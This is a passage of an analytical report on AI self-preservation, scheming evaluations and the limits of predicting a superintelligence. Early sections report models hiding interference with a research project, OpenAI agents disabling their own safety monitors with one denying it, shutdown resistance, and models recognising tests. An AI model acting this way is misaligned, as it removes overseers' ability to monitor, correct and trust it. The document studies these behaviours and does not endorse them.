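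*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, with 20 runs each, on a fictional research project that would weaken an AI's ability to report on its own states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of its runs and hid what it had done in 11. It hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Ten of the models never hid anything, though they often interfered openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

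Models misbehaved less in the most realistic tests. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, planted opportunities for misconduct in coding tasks inside Google's research software. Gemini models rarely suspected they were being tested, and they did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal.

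### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases from its internal work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the company's security team while repairing a testing system, having interpreted an instruction not to send messages as permission to do so. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

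ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues a task further than anyone wanted, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". It was still investigating whether its models had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

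Over-persistence explains the removals better than it explains the false denial, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake. To test this explanation, OpenAI could give agents many similar tasks in which the obstacle is sometimes a monitor and sometimes an equally important component that does no monitoring. If agents removed both equally often, a dislike of monitoring would not be needed to explain the removals. OpenAI said it was developing tests of this tendency but had not reported such a comparison.

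Neither agent faced shutdown, so these cases are only indirect evidence about self-preservation. But they show that agents can weaken human control during routine work, without a fictional threat. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published that July, OpenAI (2026) had already warned that models that work for longer have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

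### One shutdown and long-run extinction

None of these studies shows an AI managing its long-run extinction risk. Most presented the model with a single threat and recorded its response. The runs in *SurvAIval* lasted at most 20 turns. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also used short tasks, and found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users.

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes closer, in which agents copied themselves to another server before a scheduled shutdown. A copy could survive many dangers, but those agents copied themselves in response to the shutdown, which they had just read about. The agents on the grid sometimes reproduced, which could continue a lineage, but the researchers had given them reproduction as one of their possible moves.

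A proper test would give an agent a long project, a budget and several threats that vary in likelihood, some of them years away. The agent could spend money on the project or on precautions, and nobody would mention survival. An agent that managed its extinction risk would look for threats without being told to and spend more on the ones that mattered most. If it did this for the sake of the project, it would spend less on precautions when the project was nearly finished or another system could take over.

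### What follows for a far more capable system

The experiments support one part of the argument from instrumental goals, that a system can resist shutdown because it has work to finish, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Nothing suggests that greater intelligence would by itself remove this reason to resist, and a superintelligence would be better at noticing when it applied.

These rates can't be extrapolated to more capable systems. In Palisade's tests the most capable models resisted most, but in *SurvAIval* Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models, had the lowest rate, and its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest. Companies change their training from one model to the next, so differences between models don't isolate the effect of ability. The results also change when a sentence in the prompt changes. Thorstad adds that Palisade's models had no reason to think resisting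 would cause serious harm, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what a system would do if resisting meant causing a catastrophe.

A low rate of refusing to stop would not be enough for safety either. If a system complied with 99.9 per cent of stop requests and each request were independent, the chance of at least one refusal in 1,000 requests would be about 63 per cent. People can usually try again when a present model refuses, but they might not be able to after a single refusal by a superintelligence.

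Good results would also mean less if the system could recognise tests. Present models sometimes do, and researchers can often tell because the models mention it in their reasoning. A superintelligence that recognised every test without revealing it could pass them all even if it would resist being switched off outside a test.

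## How far a more capable agent can be predicted, and where prediction fails

Tests of current AI systems can't show how a far more capable one would behave, so forecasters have to reason about an agent much cleverer than any person. Chess players have had some practice at this since 1997, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### The move and the winner

An author can make a character's plans succeed, but can't invent plans that only a much cleverer mind would think of. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, quotes his account of trying something like this and being told by the editor John Campbell that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

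Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the general rule that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and its programmers were much weaker players than he was, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance.

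A reader of the entry objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone who took one second over each position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations. The principle therefore applies to people who have to rely on their own thinking and have limited time.

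A more capable agent is easier to predict than a less capable one when the observer already knows the best move. If checkmate in one move is available, a grandmaster is more likely than a beginner to see it.

It is much easier to predict who will win. Chess players have Elo ratings, which they gain or lose according to their results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

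E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.91 for a gap of 400 points and 0.99 for a gap of 800. As the gap grows, a weak player watching the game becomes surer of the result, even though the moves get harder to guess.

Uncertainty about a more capable agent's moves differs from uncertainty about a dice roll. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

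Handicap games show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In January 2016 the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, giving him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew three. More recently, versions of Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

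Superior intelligence can overcome a disadvantage in resources, but only up to a point. Suppose a chess engine would be 1,000 rating points stronger than its opponent from an equal start, and that giving up a knight lowers its effective rating by 800. The remaining 200-point advantage gives it an expected score of 0.76. The actual reduction depends on the players and on how long they have to think, but an engine that gave up its queen and both rooks would lose to a grandmaster however well it played.

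### What a chess game supplies

Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written it to look for winning moves. Developers can't read a modern neural network's goals from its code. An observer who correctly judges an AI's ability but mistakes its goal will confidently predict the wrong result.

Chess also has fixed rules, but *real is rich* lists other ways to win a real game, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging him, and moving the pieces when he isn't looking. *rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many possible strategies for us to find all the best ones, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us rule out many outcomes. It ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than abstract Go. A superintelligence can't beat a careful child at abstract tic-tac-toe, because either player can always force a draw, but in a real game it could offer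 the child an ice cream to lose.

Elo ratings also depend on a record of past results, and nobody has such a record for a superintelligence. Komodo's games against grandmasters give some idea of how much an extra pawn is worth, but nothing comparable shows how much a power station or an army would be worth against a superintelligence. A forecaster can say that enough intelligence would probably beat a large advantage in resources, but not how much intelligence would be enough.

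Confidence that a more capable agent will succeed is justified only where ability greatly affects the result. A superintelligence that couldn't touch the wheel would do no better than anyone else at a fair game of roulette, and chaos would make some other events nearly as hard for it to predict.

### Predicting a kind of action

Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal may still be able to predict what kind of thing it will do. Arbital's page on instrumental convergence describes a visitor to a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor could guess that intelligent beings had built it, and that the cables carried energy, without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals would require an efficient way to transport energy.

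Such a prediction is safest when it divides all the agent's options into two broad groups. Suppose an AI has to choose at the outset between gathering more resources at some point and never gathering any more. It's reasonable to expect it to keep the first option open, because never gathering more would serve few goals better. A prediction that the AI will dig for metal with pickaxes is much weaker, because there are many other ways to get metal.

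Showing that an action is better than doing nothing doesn't show that an agent will take it, because the agent may have a better option. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to fly to San Francisco but won't buy a $20,000 ticket if another airline charges $400. Similarly, the prime-number AI could get electricity by trading with people, but it would trade only if it couldn't find a better way. A forecaster who has thought of one good plan can predict that the AI will do at least that well by its own standards, but not that it will use that plan.

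A well-supported pattern can also have exceptions. Chess programs usually protect their pawns because pawns help them win. Someone who concluded that a program had a drive to protect pawns would be surprised when it sacrificed one to give checkmate. Similarly, an AI that had protected itself for years might let itself be destroyed if that served its goal better. Tarsney's doubts about how much instrumental convergence can predict apply here too, especially if the AI has rivals of similar strength.

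### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a short proof that nobody could predict a superintelligence's decisions. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues as follows:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
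4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The first step therefore leads to a contradiction and must be false.

This is Vinge's principle in the form of a proof, and it has the same limits. It shows that a less capable agent can't predict every decision a superintelligence makes, since predicting them all would let it match the superintelligence in everything. The agent may still be able to predict some of them. A beginner can tell that a grandmaster in check with only one legal move will make that move or resign, without being able to play like a grandmaster.

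The second and third steps also assume that the person makes the prediction unaided. Without becoming any smarter, an engineer might learn the superintelligence's decision before it acts by running an exact copy of it on the same input. Running the copy could be as dangerous as running the original.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what specific actions a system will take. He accepts that people could do better than random guessing, and he compares predicting an AI to predicting a physical process without following each atom. He also predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. His proof can't rule out predictions like that, because they aren't about specific actions.

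He also concludes that nobody will ever be able to make AI 100 per cent safe. This doesn't follow from the proof alone. Someone who couldn't predict any of a chess program's moves could still be certain that it would never move a bishop like a knight, if its code allowed only legal moves. Whether anybody could be as certain that a superintelligence would never harm people is a separate question.

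### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, take up that question using Turing's theorem. They imagine a checker that can take any program and any input and decide whether running the program would harm people. Now choose some program T and an input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
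2. It does something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T eventually stops. So for every T and every I, the checker would have to work out whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do that, so no such checker can exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm could solve every case of the containment problem, but accept that approximate methods might work, with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), pointed out that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. It added that we may not be entitled to the same confidence about a superintelligence.

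*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that engineers need to check only the program they are about to run, not every possible program. There is no general method for deciding whether a mathematical statement is provable, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to check. Engineers could also design an AI so that it didn't run arbitrary programs. The response conceded that an AI too complicated for anyone to understand might still be unpredictable in practice.

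Developers could go further and build the AI out of parts they had already checked. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that an ordinary neural network always stops after a fixed number of steps. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs. In principle someone could test them all, but there are usually too many. Even the Earth-sized computer imagined earlier could test every input only up to a length of about 305 bits, or 38 letters.

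Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, which they call a judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe one, so the combined system can never produce an output that the judge would reject. The difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that rejects every number greater than 1 would be easy to write, but one that can determine whether the blueprint for a new machine is dangerous would be much harder.

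Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that a safety test would fail even if it had to work for only one AI. They assume that an intelligent system can't know for certain how it will decide before it has weighed the reasons, and that a safety test would have to be simpler than the AI it tests. The AI could then run the test on itself and learn in advance how it would decide, which contradicts the first assumption.

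The first assumption is too strong. A chess program can predict that it will choose a legal move before it considers any, because its deliberations can't lead to any other kind. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that people can often predict their own decisions with high probability, as when someone is fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They concede that their argument doesn't apply to such predictions, but reply that when human survival is at stake, "probably safe" isn't good enough unless someone can prove how large the error might be.

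These arguments rule out perfect prediction of every decision and a perfect test for every program, but they still allow a reliable prediction about a particular AI. Such a prediction might fail for other reasons.

### Options we have no concepts for

The entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the tenth century trying to predict how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. He could have suggested moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning, which depends on physical laws he didn't know. Even with the blueprint of an air conditioner, he would have had no reason to think it would cool anything, and neither would a judge that knew only tenth-century science.

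In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a wider gap. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through a series of the humans' memoirs. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, and find this deeply satisfying. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when an epidemic strikes the colonies.

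In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom, and farms full of anteaters cover much of the land. The humans release the anteaters next to the colonies and kill them for enjoyment. Sometimes an anteater eats a great many ants before it is killed. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

One response would be to forbid the humans to do anything that ants wouldn't recognise. In a later memoir, the humans follow this rule when a fungus attacks the colonies. They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another memoir, the humans may only pass on information. They tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease. These restrictions make the humans easier to predict but take away most of what the ants could have gained from them.

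In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. The council decides that some ants would want to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would no longer be much like ants.

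Ants are far more limited than the man from the tenth century, who could have learned how an air conditioner works with a few years of teaching. It isn't clear whether we would be more like the ants or the man. Conitzer finds it implausible that a superintelligence would understand each subject only slightly better than a talented person could after a lifetime of study, and he suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can comprehend. But physicists use quantum theory to make extremely accurate predictions, so people can sometimes work with things they don't grasp intuitively.

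Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, stresses how limited human language is, although it may be our most important aid to thinking. If there are things we can't express, there may be strategies that a superintelligence couldn't explain to us. But whether we could understand a strategy once it was explained makes little difference to forecasting, because nobody will have explained it to us beforehand.

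Someone who understands little about a more capable agent can still make a correct broad prediction about it, but the prediction may mislead them. An ant that predicted that humans would gather resources would have been right, but it would probably have expected them to take seeds and leaves, not to cover its nest with concrete for a car park. People who predict that a superintelligence will want resources usually think of electricity, metal and land, and may be leaving out whatever it would want most.

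We understand some domains well enough to predict limits on what an agent could do in them. *strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold. Chemists have good reason to believe that no agent, however intelligent, could do this with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. The fact that nobody has seen any aliens is also weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible, since such travel would make it even harder to explain why none had reached us.

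### When the AI's picture of the world changes

A forecaster who knows an AI's goal may still mispredict its behavior if the AI changes its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls an agent's model of its environment its "ontology". An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal is no longer well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, it has to find another way to tell whether it is succeeding.

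De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. Let U₀(o) be the utility of a state o in the old model, and let φ(o given s) be the probability that a state s in the new model corresponds to o. The utility of s is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o given s) × U₀(o)

A computer chooses the translation φ and a second translation in the opposite direction so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. Both models should give the same predictions about what the agent will sense and what its actions will do.

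He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places in a row, then discovers that it has five. The best translation the program found in ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

The same translation gives a less obvious result if the agent's original goal was to stand in the third place from the left. It matches that place with the fourth place in the new corridor, and gives the middle place only about half as much value. In the original corridor, the third place from the left was also the second from the right, and the goal did not specify which description mattered. An observer who had described the goal as "third from the left" would therefore predict the wrong place.

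de Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large models. It shows that an agent can sometimes carry a goal over from one model to another, but an observer would have to know which method of translation the agent used.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) raises a more general doubt, that an AI may learn something that leaves its goal undefined. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls, and it isn't clear what it should do next. Tegmark suspects that many other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could turn out to be undefined in the same way.

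He argues that a truly well-defined goal would have to specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, though time may have no end. Only goals stated in purely physical terms, such as increasing entropy, are guaranteed to keep their meaning as an AI learns more. One of his examples is to maximise the share of matter made up of a particular organism, such as humans or E. coli. He sees no reason at present to believe that any purely physical goal would both be desirable and guarantee humanity's survival.

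Tegmark sets a higher standard for goals than an agent needs. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still put their plates on it. An AI that wanted people to be happy would only have to compare the options it had, not assign a value to every possible arrangement of particles, and most of those options might be clear enough. Tegmark's argument is more worrying if an AI could rearrange matter on a huge scale, because it would have many options that nobody considered when choosing its goal.

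The prime-number AI is partly protected because no discovery in physics could change which numbers are prime. But its goal is to extend a list, and a list is a physical thing. The AI might face the same kind of question as the agent in the corridor if it had to decide whether a number still counts as listed when its digits are stored in a form that no machine could ever read back.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined Tegmark's challenge and three others. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thought they called for some caution about predictions based on instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis. He also described this framework as the only one available for predicting an AI's goals and motivations, which is a reason to use it carefully but doesn't show that it is right.

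### Whether the goal would last

An AI might replace its goal even if it understood that goal perfectly. The main reason to expect it wouldn't is that an agent judges any proposed change by its current goals. Tegmark illustrates this by asking whether someone would accept a brain implant that made him more intelligent but left him wanting to kill his loved ones, and hardly anyone would.

Tegmark nevertheless doubts that goals would last. Children don't keep all their goals as they grow up and become more intelligent. He sees no evidence that goals stop changing above some level of intelligence, and suggests that more intelligent people may even be more inclined to change theirs. He also points out that humans now understand what evolution "designed" them for and often defeat that purpose, for instance by drinking diet soda, which satisfies a taste for sugar without supplying energy.

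A person who drinks diet soda wants something sweet and never had the goal of storing energy, so diet soda is a poor example of an agent changing its goal. Similarly, if an AI never had the goal its designers intended, a forecaster who relied on the designers' description of that goal would be wrong from the start.

Growing up is a better example, but children don't choose how their brains develop, while an AI might be able to control changes to its own code. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines Omohundro's theory as a forecast, notes that some people do want to improve their own abilities but many others reject high-powered careers. The theory therefore has to make one of two assumptions, neither of them obvious: that AIs would differ from many humans in this respect, or that these humans would want the same things as an AI if they became superintelligent.

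Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might also change its goal deliberately, to become better at bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. This would work only if others could see at least part of its utility function.

Suppose a rival threatens to destroy chips that would find 100 primes unless the prime-number AI hands over electricity worth 30 primes. If the AI cares only about primes and believes the threat, it hands over the electricity. But if it had already changed its utility function to count giving in to a threat as a loss of 200 primes, it would refuse. A rival who could see this would gain nothing by making the threat. The AI would expect to find more primes by making the change as long as the chance of the rival destroying the chips anyway was below 30 per cent.

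In this case, the AI changes its goal *because* it wants primes. Afterwards it would sometimes give up primes to resist a threat, which an observer who knew only the original goal wouldn't expect. Miller and colleagues think this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, since an AI's intelligence would influence which changes it made to its goals. It conflicts with a strong version of the thesis, on which intelligence has no influence on goals. Bostrom's version is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can still be true.

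An AI that designs its own successor has much the same problem as a human forecaster, because it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* compares this to a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player can't predict those thoughts, but has to be confident that they will be aimed at winning. An agent is reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it would want to think.

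Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent would persist as it modified itself, and sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such results matter because even a small risk of losing a goal accumulates over many modifications. If each successor has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the original goal, and these chances are independent, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting through 100 replacements. At 99.9 per cent, it has about a 90 per cent chance. An AI that cared about its goal would try to make each successor as likely as possible to keep it, or would build fewer successors.

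The argument that agents protect their goals is therefore good reason to expect an AI to *try* to keep its goal, unless changing the goal would better serve it. The argument is weaker evidence that the AI would succeed, and it is of little use in predicting an AI that never had a settled goal.

### What each prediction depends on

Some predictions about the prime-number AI depend on much more than others do:

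| What the forecaster has to know | Example | How the prediction could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | It won't send a message faster than light | Physicists are wrong about the law |
| That it has some long-term goal | It will try to secure a supply of energy | Its goal forbids this, or there is a better way that nobody has thought of |
| What the goal is | It will use most of its energy to find primes | It learned a different goal, or its goal has changed |
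| How much it discounts the future | It will spend a century on safety before it starts | It is slightly less patient than expected |
| Which human motives it has | It will spare people out of pity | It feels no pity, or wants something else more |

A forecaster can be most confident about the predictions in the first row, provided that the limit is real and not a conjecture that could prove false, like the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These predictions are also the least informative, because they only cover what the AI won't do.

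The more assumptions a forecaster has to make, the less confident she can be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she is 99 per cent sure of the relevant physics. Assuming she is right about that, she is 90 per cent sure that the AI has a long-term goal for which it would want energy. Assuming it has such a goal, she is 60 per cent sure that the goal is, and will remain, to find primes. Assuming all of this, she puts the chance that the AI is patient enough to spend a century on safety first at 30 per cent. Her confidence in the first four predictions can then be no higher than about 99, 89, 53 and 16 per cent.

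The prediction about the century of safety work is especially sensitive to the discount rate. With the hazard rates used earlier, the delay is worthwhile at a discount rate of 0.09 per cent a year but not at 0.1 per cent. No one could detect such a small difference by watching the AI for a few years. Even a forecaster who knew the AI's goal and discount rate exactly couldn't tell how it would treat people, because concern for its own survival can lead it to protect them or to get rid of them.

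To predict that an AI will spare people out of pity, a forecaster has to assume that it feels pity, that its pity extends to humans, and that no stronger desire overrides it. If she gives each assumption a 50 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, she should put the chance that the AI spares people out of pity at about 12 per cent. Evidence about how the AI was made could change these estimates a great deal. For example, if engineers had copied it from a particular person's brain, people who knew that person could help estimate all three chances.
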